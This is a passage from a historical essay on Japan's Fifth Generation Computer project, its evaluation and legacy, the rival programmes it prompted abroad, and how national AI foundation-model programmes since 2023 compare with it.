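MITI and the companies set up ICOT in April 1982. MITI paid the whole research budget, and *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. The three pairs of mainframe makers had received close to the same amount in the 1970s, but over five years instead of eleven.

| Stage | Financial years | Main purpose | Approximate budget (billion yen) |
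|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technology and PSI | 8 |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Smaller parallel systems | 22 |
| Final | 1989–91 | Complete prototype | 21 |
| Extension | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 |

Fuchi borrowed his researchers from rival computer companies, usually for about three years. He began with some 40, all under 35, and had more than 80 by 1986 (*A byte closer to 'thinking' computer*, The Christian Science Monitor). ICOT designed the languages and set the direction, but outside firms supplied most of the labour. By 1991 ICOT had 90 researchers, while about 500 people in the companies and in software houses worked on the project as contractors.

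The same companies went on developing their own mainframes, and several were also working on MITI's supercomputer project. None of them had to depend on logic programming for its business. This protected Japan from a costly mistake, but it probably also weakened the pressure on ICOT. Unlike in the VLSI project, the companies were spending only MITI's money, on technology they did not expect to sell soon, so they had less reason to object to ICOT's direction.

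### Chances to change course

The project's central hypothesis was that future computers would mainly perform inference from stored knowledge, and that logic programming was the right language for it. ICOT planned each stage at the end of the one before, and its budget was supposed to depend on what it had achieved, so it had regular opportunities to reconsider this hypothesis.

Nishikawa and colleagues wrote that they would verify KL0's usefulness once PSI was complete. They used microcode so that PSI could also run experimental languages, including Concurrent Prolog. This was a sensible way to begin, because PSI gave ICOT a working tool while leaving open the choice of language for the parallel machines.

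ICOT made its largest revision around the end of the initial stage, when it replaced Prolog with GHC as the basis for parallel work. The change was fairly easy because little parallel software existed. It could also have led ICOT to doubt its hypothesis that a single language could serve both hardware and artificial intelligence, since the language it chose for parallel hardware could not search automatically. ICOT could have funded a parallel Prolog as a rival to KL1, or compared both with a functional language. Instead, it treated the difficulty as a fault in Prolog and kept the hypothesis.

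Fuchi listed acquiring large amounts of knowledge as one of the field's basic problems. The project's plans had included large electronic dictionaries, but in the mid-1980s this work moved to a separate national institute, where it had its own staff and money. ICOT then concentrated on processing knowledge rather than collecting it, so it could meet its targets for a fast inference machine without showing that anyone could supply the machine with enough knowledge to be useful.

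The next opportunity came in 1988–89, when ICOT moved to the final stage and committed itself to large machines built for KL1. Its leaders had already declared the founding conjecture substantially confirmed, after only four years and before any large parallel inference machine existed. In 1987 Fuchi still expected inference machines to replace general-purpose computers. ICOT spread its hardware risk by building five models, but all five depended on KL1, so they offered little protection if the language was the wrong choice.

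According to Uchida, the first clear evidence that KL1 and PIMOS could solve a large problem in artificial intelligence came when MGTP ran on a PIM in late 1991, the tenth year of a ten-year project. The delay was partly unavoidable, because nobody could test a large parallel machine before building one. But ICOT could have tested the choice of language earlier, by giving the same problems to programmers using KL1, Prolog and Lisp on the Multi-PSI and ordinary workstations.

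MITI extended the project by a year for evaluation and halved its annual budget. By then almost all of ICOT's major software, including PIMOS, was written in KL1 and ran only on ICOT's inference machines. In June 1992 ICOT announced a smaller follow-on project to move the software to ordinary Unix computers.

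## What the Fifth Generation project left, and who copied it, 1983–1995

In June 1992, as the Fifth Generation project's planned ten years ended, MITI and ICOT invited foreign researchers to Tokyo to evaluate it. Most of them were friends of the project. Shapiro (1992), whose Concurrent Prolog had influenced ICOT's main language, KL1, compared the workshop to psychological warfare against the two MITI officials who attended. He described the troops as the "Logic Programming Mafia", who stood up one after another to praise ICOT and ask MITI to keep it open.

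In his contribution to the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Keith Clark of Imperial College, who had helped to invent this family of languages, declared a vested interest. The German logician Wolfgang Bibel had shared the vision of the project's leader, Kazuhiro Fuchi, since 1979. Evan Tick, an American computer scientist, had worked full-time at ICOT. Praise from people with such ties is somewhat less reliable, but they had no reason to exaggerate the project's faults, and several of them listed the same ones.

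### What the reviewers thought

The reviewers particularly admired the operating system PIMOS and GHC, the language on which ICOT based KL1. Overbeek wrote in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92* (1992) that he had expected little from the theorem-proving work and was surprised to find that a young team had proved an open theorem. He also thought ICOT had put too little effort into making its applications as good as possible, rather than just good enough for a demonstration.

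Tick wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. He thought they had overlooked the project's effect on people. ICOT brought together engineers from rival companies, gave them electronic mail and encouraged them to publish abroad, which was unusual in Japanese corporate research in the early 1980s. It also produced an unusually high number of PhDs for Japan, and several professors. Tick admitted that he had no figures to support these impressions.

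The bluntest assessment came from Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, who had written KL1 programs in a joint project with ICOT. Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, posed a series of questions and answered most of them in a word or two:

| Question | Stevens's answer |
|---|---|
| Can logic programming support a complete and useful computer system? | Yes |
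| Is such a system so much easier to use that people will switch at once? | No |
| Does special hardware run knowledge-based systems faster than general-purpose hardware? | No |
| Will knowledge-based systems become a major alternative to object-oriented ones? | Probably not |
| Did the project make Japan more visible in computer science? | Absolutely yes |

Stevens thought much of the argument about the project came from confusing basic research with product development. A negative result is useful in basic research but a failure in product development. Bibel (1992) made a similar distinction in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*. He wrote that the project had so far been a total failure in economic impact, but he rejected that test for basic research and judged the project an outstanding success.

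This defence is fair to the researchers but a little generous to the plan. ICOT had promised prototypes of a new kind of computer, and Fuchi had expected inference machines to replace ordinary ones. Shapiro and other supporters had hoped ten years would be enough to prove logic programming superior and to start commercial applications. Shapiro thought ICOT's applications had shown that the approach was practical, but not that it was better. He blamed this partly on the shortage of time and partly on the artificial setting, since the people writing the applications did not need them.

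Haridi and Sundström, the Swedish reviewers, blamed the fixed ten-year plan. They thought ICOT had advanced the field in its early and middle years, then spent most of the last four building what it had already designed. Researchers elsewhere had meanwhile found ways to combine Prolog's automatic search with the parallel processes of languages such as GHC, but too late for ICOT to use them. ICOT had also caused itself trouble by switching from Prolog to KL1, because its teams could no longer make good use of much of their early work on human language and constraints. It ended up with two incompatible lines of software, as CII and ICL had with their computers.

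### Special machines and ordinary ones

Clark asked ICOT whether it had needed to build five parallel inference machines. He pointed out that nobody had yet compared them with ordinary processors that anyone could buy, so Stevens's flat "no" was an expert's judgement rather than the result of a controlled test.

Bibel believed specialised circuits probably did help with logic, but ordinary machines were improving too fast for the advantage to last. Suppose designers set out to build a specialised processor three times as fast as the best ordinary one then available. They take three years, while ordinary processors double in speed every eighteen months. By the time they finish, ordinary processors are four times as fast as they were at the start, so the specialised one is a quarter slower. The designers can aim for a bigger advantage, but they have to repeat the effort for every new generation,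 and they sell far fewer machines to pay for it.

Haridi and Sundström dated the general shift away from dedicated hardware to 1985, three years into the project. ICOT stayed with its own processors, and they suggested this was perhaps because of how the whole project was organised. They would have preferred ICOT to work out which small additions to a standard chip would help symbolic programs.

By 1992 the makers of large commercial parallel computers, such as Intel and Thinking Machines, were building them from standard microprocessors. ICOT's machines were up to date in some respects. According to Tick, the PIM/m, like Intel's machines, used wormhole routing, in which a switch starts passing a message on before all of it has arrived. Haridi and Sundström noted that three of the PIMs kept copies of data consistent across neighbouring processors' fast memories, as successful commercial machines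 were beginning to do. But they criticised the lack of hardware support for a global address space, in which any processor can refer directly to any part of the memory. Without one, it is harder to move work between processors while a program is running.

Tick saw ICOT as working from the top down. It began with a language for symbolic problems and then built machines to suit it, while commercial makers began with fast processors and gradually added better software. He thought either side might be first to close the gap between software and hardware. He also recognised that the commercial companies could keep their customers along the way, because their languages changed slowly. ICOT had asked users to change their hardware and their language together. Tick recognised, too, that a new routing method is easier to add to someone else's machine than a new language is.

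In *Report on FGCS Project* (1992), Hervé Gallaire, a French specialist in logic and databases, suggested writing a payroll package with ICOT's technology and comparing it with a conventional one on speed, cost, and the time needed to develop, maintain and adapt it. This would have been a good experiment because every large company already knew what its existing payroll program cost to run.

### KLIC

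Almost all the reviewers wanted ICOT to move its software to ordinary computers. As long as KL1 ran properly only on ICOT's own machines, few outsiders could try it, find its faults or build on it. ICOT had lent some of its hardware to foreign laboratories, but Haridi and Sundström reported that the laboratories had made little effective use of it.

The follow-on project did what the reviewers asked. Its main product was KLIC, a system that translates KL1 programs into C, the language of most Unix software. The computer's own C compiler then turns the C code into machine code suited to its processor, so ICOT no longer had to design anything for a particular machine. When a manufacturer brought out a faster workstation, KL1 users could recompile their programs and benefit immediately.

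ICOT's *KLIC version 1* reports that KLIC was more than twice as fast as modern versions of Prolog, with programs of the same size or smaller. KL1 had an advantage in this comparison because it never backtracks. More importantly, the same description reports that KLIC efficiently ran programs that had previously needed special hardware to run well. ICOT's *KLIC version 2* added support for parallel computers and networks of workstations.

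In a 2018 lecture, *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages"), Kazunori Ueda, who designed GHC, put the cost of the two-year follow-on project at 2.8 billion yen. This was about 5 per cent of the main project's cost, and it also paid for other work. Moving off the inference machines was therefore cheap, partly because so few people outside ICOT depended on them. The project had limited its own options for ten years, but it had not locked anyone else in.

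KLIC has also aged much better than the machines it replaced. Ueda's group revived it in 2016 and found that one processor core ran KL1 ten times as fast as ten processors had twenty years earlier. If those ten had shared the work perfectly, the new core was a hundred times as fast as one of them. Ueda's *KL1 to C compiler system* (2018), a maintenance release, runs on Linux and Mac computers.

### Ueda and the critics of logic programming

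Ueda argues that a large project has academic, economic, social and human results, at home and abroad, and that adding them up into one score makes no sense. He also warns that evaluators can hardly ever compare a project with its alternatives, because nobody carries those out. Even 25 years later, he thought it too early for an academic verdict on the Fifth Generation's ideas.

Ueda's best evidence is the number of later languages that drew on concurrent logic programming. Concurrent constraint programming generalised the way processes in KL1, the project's language, wait for information from each other. Constraint Handling Rules, a language for writing programs that solve systems of constraints, extended the idea further. Ueda also lists IBM's X10, a language for large parallel computers, and Swift, a scripting language for scientific computing unrelated to Apple's language of the same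 name. Ian Foster, one of Swift's designers, told Ueda that it was really concurrent logic programming in another form.

Most of these descendants kept the method of coordinating processes but dropped the larger claim that logic should unite artificial intelligence and computer hardware. Tick's *The deevolution of concurrent logic programming languages* describes a similar retreat in the languages themselves. Their designers gradually gave up features that were hard to implement efficiently, while programmers increasingly found that they could manage without them.

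The American computer scientist Carl Hewitt blames logic programming more directly. He argues in *Middle History of Logic Programming* (2009) that it was verbose, gave programmers no good way to organise large systems, and ran much less efficiently than programs that send each other messages. Hewitt was promoting a rival approach, the actor model, which he had developed and in which computing consists of such messages.

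Hewitt also argues on theoretical grounds that deduction cannot account for all of computing, contrary to Kowalski's hope. Suppose two travellers request the last seat on a train at the same moment. A logical rule can give the seat to the first request to arrive, but deduction from the rules and the requests cannot show which one that will be, because the order depends on small physical delays in the network.

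This is a good argument against a philosophical claim, but it does not explain what happened to ICOT. A GHC process can accept whichever request it receives first. Whether that still counts as logic makes no difference to the traveller or to a company deciding whether to buy the computer.

Hewitt also lists two causes unrelated to logic. Single processors were rapidly getting faster, and messages between processors were slow. He adds that Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. This is broadly true of the parallel machines, but Mitsubishi Electric had sold the earlier PSI workstation.

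Despite Ueda's warning, some partial comparisons are possible. The market for Lisp machines, which American companies sold for artificial intelligence work, collapsed from about 1987, when ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough. The inference machines would therefore probably have struggled even without logic programming. But KL1 still found few users after KLIC removed the need for special machines. The critics have a stronger case here, although a better language might also have failed against C, which by 1994 had a huge stock of programs, libraries and trained programmers that KL1 largely lacked.

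### AI research in Japan outside ICOT

ICOT was the most visible AI project in Japan, but its share of the country's AI research is hard to estimate because most companies did not report their spending by subject. Its size can be compared with that of MITI's other software projects. Cusumano puts the budget of the largest, Sigma, at about 25 billion yen of public and private money between 1985 and 1990. Sigma, which tried to spread standard Unix programming tools through the industry, was nearly as large as ICOT in the same period, at about 5 billion yen a year. A smaller project, FASET, had 2.2 billion yen to study how computers might generate programs from formal descriptions of what the programs should do.

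Cusumano concluded that the leading Japanese companies were together exploring nearly all the available software technologies. He was writing about software development, not AI as a whole, but the same companies were ICOT's contractors, and their AI work was similarly varied. Expert systems were widespread in Japanese industry, and companies did not need an inference machine to adopt them. In 1994 the Stanford University News Service reported that the manufacturer Sekisui estimated that one such system saved it about $8 million a year. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the American study behind the report, said Japanese companies adopted the technology "without endless analysis and discussion".

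Japan also had a strong tradition of research on neural networks, which adjust the strength of connections between simple units as they learn from examples. Kunihiko Fukushima, at the broadcaster NHK's research laboratories, published his neocognitron in 1980. It recognised handwritten characters by detecting small features in one layer and combining them in the next, an arrangement that later image-recognition networks used. Shun-ichi Amari at the University of Tokyo worked on the mathematics of learning. From 1986 the ATR laboratories near Kyoto studied speech recognition and translation, and in the late 1980s Alex Waibel and his colleagues there developed a neural network that recognised speech sounds even when their timing varied.

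Statistical and example-based methods also survived. In 1984 Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University proposed that a computer could translate a sentence by finding similar ones that people had already translated. From 1987 Hitachi, an ICOT contractor, used fuzzy logic to control trains on the Sendai subway. Fuzzy logic allows statements to be partly true. MITI itself supported a separate laboratory for fuzzy engineering from 1989.

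ICOT therefore did not end any of the main alternatives in Japan, but they may not all have had enough money and staff to succeed or fail on their merits. Fukushima's group was small, and no neural-network project of the 1980s came close to the roughly 600 people who worked on the Fifth Generation at its peak. But most of those people came from computer companies and worked on processors, operating systems and compilers. There is little reason to think the companies would otherwise have lent them to study neural networks, which few computer scientists anywhere took seriously in 1982.

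### Real World Computing

MITI's next programme, Real World Computing, began in 1992 and was almost the opposite of the Fifth Generation. It focused on "soft" information processing, meaning the handling of incomplete or ambiguous information such as speech, images and gestures. Its planners included neural networks, optical computing and massively parallel machines, and deliberately left the detailed targets open. They proposed a budget of $30–40 million a year for ten years, close to ICOT's average of about $38 million.

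MITI could change direction because the first project had created no large group of users to protect. The new organisation was also looser, with many of its research themes placed in company laboratories and partners in Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Singapore. Stevens had recommended a similar structure to Japan in 1992, with smaller, more independent groups and less central control.

In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven thought the Fifth Generation plan was as relevant in 1992 as it had been ten years earlier, and found the documents for the new programme, Real World Computing, strikingly similar. Stevens wondered whether Real World Computing was a step away from taking risks. It had so many themes and such flexible targets that it was unlikely to fail as conspicuously as ICOT had, but this also made it harder to learn from. ICOT, by contrast,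 had asked whether one language could serve both knowledge processing and parallel hardware, and came close to an answer.

Real World Computing was right that learning from data would matter, but the large successes of neural networks came about twenty years later and depended on far more data and computing power. One of the programme's most useful products was SCore, a more modest software system that made a cluster of ordinary PCs work as one parallel computer and again relied on hardware that anyone could buy.

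### The foreign response

When MITI announced the Fifth Generation, Japanese companies had just overtaken American ones in memory chips, and many people in Europe and the United States expected the same to happen in computers. According to Stevens, the project led to the creation of the British Alvey programme, the American consortium MCC, the European laboratory ECRC and the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, where Haridi and Sundström worked. Overbeek and Clark also thought ICOT had prompted a great deal of research abroad.

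The reaction had other causes too. American computer companies were already worried about the cost of research, and MCC let them share it. At DARPA, the US military research agency, Robert Kahn wanted a large programme in machine intelligence for his own reasons, and the Japanese threat helped him get it through Congress. In Britain, researchers had complained for years about the poor funding of AI, and a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom gave them an opportunity to argue for more.

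| Programme | Approximate size | Main approaches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvey (Britain, 1983–88) | £350 million, £200 million of it public | Chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems, human–computer interfaces | Many collaborations and prototypes, few major products |
| MCC (United States, from 1983) | Tens of millions of dollars a year from member companies | Chip design and packaging, software, databases, AI | Some useful tools; the Cyc project became a separate company |
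| Strategic Computing (United States, 1983–93) | $1 billion | Several parallel computers; vision, speech and expert systems | Progress in speech and parallel computing; military demonstrators fell short |
| ECRC (Munich, from 1984) | One laboratory, funded by Bull, ICL and Siemens | Logic programming, constraints, databases | Constraint software that companies used commercially |

Only ECRC closely copied ICOT's choice of logic programming. Alvey's organisers spread the money over about two hundred collaborative projects and required companies to work with each other or with universities. Some of these projects used logic programming, but others were unrelated to it. At the Alvey Vision Conference in 1988, for instance, Chris Harris and Mike Stephens presented a simple mathematical method for finding corners in an image, which engineers still use.

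MCC ran several separate programmes, and member companies could choose which ones to fund. Its best-known AI project, Cyc, began in 1984 under Douglas Lenat. Lenat believed that computers lacked common sense because nobody had given them the ordinary facts that people take for granted, so his staff set out to enter those facts by hand. ICOT had largely left this problem aside. Cyc did not solve it either, but researchers learned something from its failure that they could not have learned from a faster inference machine.

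Strategic Computing was the largest of the programmes and probably the most varied. DARPA funded very different parallel machines, including the Connection Machine, with up to 65,536 tiny processors, and Carnegie Mellon's Warp, in which data flowed through a line of more powerful ones. DARPA also planned three military demonstrations, including a self-driving vehicle. Progress on the vehicle was disappointing, and in 1987 new managers cut back much of the AI research. But the programme also helped fund Carnegie Mellon's work on robot vans, and in 1989 Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network there, ALVINN, to steer one by imitating a human driver, whereas the original plan had relied mainly on hand-written rules.

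### Flagship and the Knowledge Crunching Machine

Alvey and ECRC both paid for unusual computers, and in November 1989 ICL's technical journal carried papers on one from each.

Flagship was a parallel machine that ICL developed with Imperial College and the University of Manchester under Alvey. It ran functional languages, in which a program is a set of mathematical functions. The method behind it is called graph reduction. To work out (3 + 4) × (3 + 4), for example, the machine does the following:

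1. It represents the calculation as a small network, with a multiplication at the top. Since both halves are the same, both inputs of the multiplication point to a single addition.
2. Any free processor can pick up the addition, because all the numbers it needs are there. It replaces the addition with 7.
3. Both inputs of the multiplication now point to 7, so a processor can replace the multiplication with 49.

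The machine calculates the shared part only once. In a large program, thousands of parts may be ready at once, and processors can reduce them in any order without changing the answer. Flagship shared ICOT's aim of finding parallel work without making the programmer schedule every step, but it used functions instead of logic. ICOT had not funded a competing project of this kind in Japan.

ICL never sold a general-purpose Flagship computer. It continued the work in a European project with Bull and Siemens, and in 1994 launched a parallel database server called Goldrush. Goldrush used standard processors and ran ordinary database software under Unix, so customers did not have to learn a functional language. ICL still used what it had learnt about dividing data among processors.

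ECRC's Knowledge Crunching Machine was closer to ICOT's PSI. It was a fast Prolog processor with the same kind of tagged memory. Unlike PSI, it plugged into a Unix workstation, which handled the screen, files and network. A user could speed up Prolog without giving up other software, much as ICL's customers could attach a special search unit to a normal mainframe. This made the machine easier to adopt, but ordinary processors kept improving, and it did not lead to a successful line of products.

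ECRC had more lasting success with software. Its language CHIP added constraints to Prolog. Suppose a planner wants to place two jobs, X and Y, on days 1 to 10, with X at least seven days after Y. Plain Prolog might test all 100 pairs of days. CHIP first removes the days that cannot work, leaving days 1 to 3 for Y and days 8 to 10 for X. That leaves nine pairs, of which six are valid. With dozens of jobs, this pruning can make an otherwise infeasible search practical. Bull and ICL both based commercial products on CHIP, and companies used constraint programming to schedule factories, crews and deliveries. ICOT had also worked on constraints, but ECRC kept the automatic search that ICOT had dropped from KL1, and constraints and search are most useful together.

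### Did the copying narrow the field?

Rival governments copied the size and urgency of the Fifth Generation much more than its commitment to logic programming. ICOT spent about $417 million, the American Strategic Computing programme about $1 billion, and Britain's Alvey programme the equivalent of about $500 million. Even if a tenth of the American and British money had gone to logic programming, which is probably too high for the American programme, logic programming would have received only about 30 per cent of the combined total, including the 22 per cent spent by ICOT.

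Much of this money was also new. Without the Japanese project, the Thatcher government would probably not have spent £200 million on computer research, and DARPA would probably not have received quite so much. ICOT's choice of logic programming drew more researchers around the world into that field, but governments reacting to the project also funded functional computers, speech recognition, machine vision and several kinds of parallel hardware. The number of different designs being researched worldwide therefore grew.

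The designs were less independent than their number suggests, because most of the large AI projects were built on the assumption that an intelligent program would work mainly from knowledge that people had written down as facts and rules. Expert systems at MCC, the Pilot's Associate that DARPA planned for fighter aircraft, and ICOT's legal reasoning program all depended on such knowledge. If entering it turned out to be too slow, or the rules failed in unfamiliar cases, a project would be affected whether it used Lisp, Prolog or KL1. When expert systems disappointed their buyers in the late 1980s, funding for AI fell in several countries at once.

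Research on systems that learn from data survived partly inside the big programmes, in ALVINN and the DARPA speech projects, and partly in places that were not responding to Japan. IBM's speech group under Frederick Jelinek had been using statistical methods since the 1970s. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped revive neural networks in the 1980s, moved in 1987 to Toronto, where a Canadian research institute supported his work with a small fraction of what any of the national programmes spent.

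## National AI programmes since 2023

Most national AI programmes now fund neural networks, which the state programmes of the 1980s mostly left to small groups. The usual goal is a foundation model, a large network trained on general data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Most of these models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and many run on chips from one American company, Nvidia. Governments want their own models because the strongest ones belong to a few American and Chinese companies. The programmes differ considerably in how they pursue this goal.

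| Programme | What the state provides | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's contest, from 2025 | Use of AI chips | Five teams, falling to two |
| South Korea's frontier project, from 2027 | 4.7 trillion won of investment | A company or group not yet chosen |
| EU gigafactories | About €10 billion, mostly not yet committed | Up to seven consortia |
| Japan's NEDO projects | Research funding | Separate teams with different aims |
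| US Genesis Mission | Federal data and supercomputers | National laboratories and partner companies |
| China's rule on data centres | A protected market | Chinese chipmakers |

### South Korea's contest

In June 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest to build home-grown models that perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best. Fifteen teams applied, according to Inven Global, and the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It lent them GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two were left.

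The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) describes the ministry's test of originality. A team could use open-source tools, but it had to develop its own model design and train the whole model from scratch. The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud under this rule in January 2026 because it had used freely licensed encoders with weights that somebody else had already trained. These encoders convert video and sound into a form the rest of the model can use, and weights are the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns.

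The ministry scored each model out of 100, with 40 points for standard tests, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. In January LG came first in all three categories, with 90.2 points in total. The ministry eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud, then reopened the contest to fill a vacant place, which the start-up Motif Technologies won.

The ministry eliminated Motif's new model even though by August it had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one figure. Upstage had scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first among those from outside the United States and China.

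The index supplied 25 of the 40 points for tests, so each index point was worth a quarter of a point, and Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to 4. The gap between the best and worst teams in the users' evaluation was 5 points, enough to cancel that lead. The ministry said Motif had done less well on usability, which is reasonable to test in a model meant for factories and public offices. Motif filed an objection, asking for detailed scores and whether the users had known whose model they were trying (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

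According to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026), Motif had earned high marks for designing its own model and building its own tokeniser, which splits text into units. The ministry did not object to the design. But a contest that gives so much weight to immediate usefulness tends to favour large companies with products to put a model in, even when a small company's model is more original.

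A government choosing a single champion in January would probably have picked LG, whose next model came last of the four on the August index. The two rounds used different tests, so last place does not show that LG's work got worse. Still, the August leader had not been in the contest when LG won.

Eliminated teams could still receive state support. In September a group led by Naver Cloud beat one led by SK Telecom for a separate government project to develop a model specialised in cybersecurity, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

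### Ten thousand GPUs for one project

Motif's score of 47 was well short of the 57 or so that the 95 per cent target required, and the leading American model scored 63. In October the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, announced a second and much larger project to build a frontier model, meaning one close to the most capable in the world. The state would invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Some 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs, compared with the roughly 1,000 GPUs that each team still in the contest was getting, and the rest would pay for training data. Companies would have to match the state's money.

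Ryu said the ministry had asked companies and experts whether giving more GPUs to competing teams would close the gap. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026) reports that they agreed the country should concentrate its resources. In 1960 Japan's manufacturers had persuaded MITI not to form a single computer company, so the Korean firms' answer is some evidence that size matters more in AI than it did in computers. But the firms also had a lot to gain from a project with ten times as many GPUs. Ryu thought matching the richest American companies was unrealistic and hoped to come close to the best Chinese models.

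The ministry first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that it had switched to an open call, and from grants to shareholdings, to avoid favouring particular companies. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, still warned that a company with 16 trillion won of public and private capital could amount to a monopoly for one group (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*). The ministry has not decided whether to create such a company. It expects to choose the recipients around February 2027, when it also plans to name the contest's two finalists.

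The contest is to continue with more emphasis on models for particular industries. Bae argued that many businesses need something cheaper, faster or more specialised than a huge general model (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubted this would last and predicted that companies and public bodies would use the frontier model once it existed (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). If that happens, South Korea will have gone from five national models to one or two in a few years.

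### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union is helping to pay for computing centres and leaving the choice of models to their users. In July 2026 EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys supercomputers, invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories". The tender calls for four medium-sized centres with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Public funds would cover about €10 billion of the cost, and private investors would provide another €20 billion.

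Most of the public money depends on a budget that the EU has yet to adopt. A preliminary outline, EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), set aside €100 million of current EU funds for each medium-sized centre and €200 million for each large one, or €1 billion in all. The unadopted budget, for 2028–35, would provide another €4 billion, with €400 million for each medium-sized centre and €800 million for each large one. National governments would match both sums, bringing the total to €10 billion. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium-sized centres to February 2027 because some member states needed more time to finish their budgets.

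In return for the money, public bodies get computing time, which they can offer to researchers and companies. This makes the state an early customer, a little like Japan's leasing company JECC. A company or other body under EU control has to lead each bid. The outline's criteria for scoring bids are technical quality, likely impact, finances, the number of chips and the price per hour.

These rules "encourage" bidders to consider European hardware where it is competitive, especially in the second phase, but do not prescribe a make of chip or a kind of model. However, the scoring makes proven chips from an established supplier a safer choice than unfamiliar ones. It adjusts for each chip's performance, and a bidder using a chip that is not on the official list must justify its own performance figure. The bid with the cheapest computing after this adjustment gets the most points for price.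 european.cloud (2026) reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

*AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, by the European Commission official Ceccarelli (2026), puts Europe's dependence on foreign AI technology at about 100 per cent and lists supplier lock-in among the risks. The gigafactories could increase the variety of European models by renting large computers to groups that could never afford to buy them, but they could also make Europe more dependent on American chips.

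France's Mistral looks more like a national champion. Three French researchers founded it in 2023, and it develops its own models and runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres. It has not kept pace with its American and Chinese rivals, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). Unlike CII, Mistral did not come out of a government-arranged merger, and private investors supply most of its capital. In 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for producing chips, became its largest shareholder.

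France's new public supercomputer bears the name of Alice Recoque, who led the design of CII's Mitra 15. Its main processors come from AMD.

### Japan, the United States and China

NEDO, a Japanese public agency for industrial research, funds teams with different aims, and at least one builds openly on a foreign model. NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発* describes a model that the company Asilla is developing to recognise unusual events in security-camera footage. Asilla starts from Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and continues training it on its own collection of eight million recorded events. Using a foreign model this way would have disqualified the project from South Korea's contest. The other projects in NEDO's *競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発* include a language model for long documents and two models that generate video.

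Reusing a foreign model lets a small company try an idea it could not otherwise afford. Asilla still depends on Alibaba for future versions, but it can keep using the one it has. It may also gain some technical variety from Qwen3.5's design. A standard transformer compares each word of a text with the earlier ones, while Qwen3.5 uses a calculation that needs less computing in three-quarters of its layers. A team that trains a conventional transformer from scratch owns more of its model but may add less variety to model design.

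The Genesis Mission in the United States shares scientific resources and does not pick a national model. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and data so that AI systems could use them. The following month 24 organisations signed agreements to take part. They included competitors such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the chipmaker Cerebras, whose dinner-plate-sized processors work quite differently from Nvidia's.

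China's chip policy is the most restrictive of the six. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the authorities had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Huawei is the best-known of several Chinese suppliers, so the rule does not by itself create one national champion.

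### Comparing them with the ES computers and ICOT

When Soviet ministries adopted IBM's architecture, factories stopped making other data-processing computers. The AI programmes have not ended a rival approach. South Korea's companies were already building transformers before the contest began, and none had to abandon a different line of research to enter. The frontier project could come closer to the Soviet case if it drew in most of the country's experienced researchers and computing power, but the designs it displaced would probably be other transformers.

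Another difference is that ICOT funded an approach few companies would have pursued by themselves, while most of today's programmes fund more of what companies are already doing. If large transformers turn out to have a serious limit, these programmes will offer few alternatives.

South Korea's originality rule ensures that each team controls its own model, but not that the teams have different ideas. Five companies can each start from random weights and still produce similar models, because they train on much of the same public text, use the same chips and aim at the same tests.

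China's rule is more comparable to the Soviet decision, because it makes customers give up a technology they already use. It may increase the variety of hardware worldwide by guaranteeing buyers for chips that could not yet compete with Nvidia's, while reducing the choice inside Chinese data centres.

Users of AI models are probably less dependent on one supplier than ICL's customers were. People give most models their instructions in ordinary language, so a company can try another supplier's model on the same work and compare the results. If it switches, it may have to repeat some testing and retraining, but it rarely has to rewrite everything.

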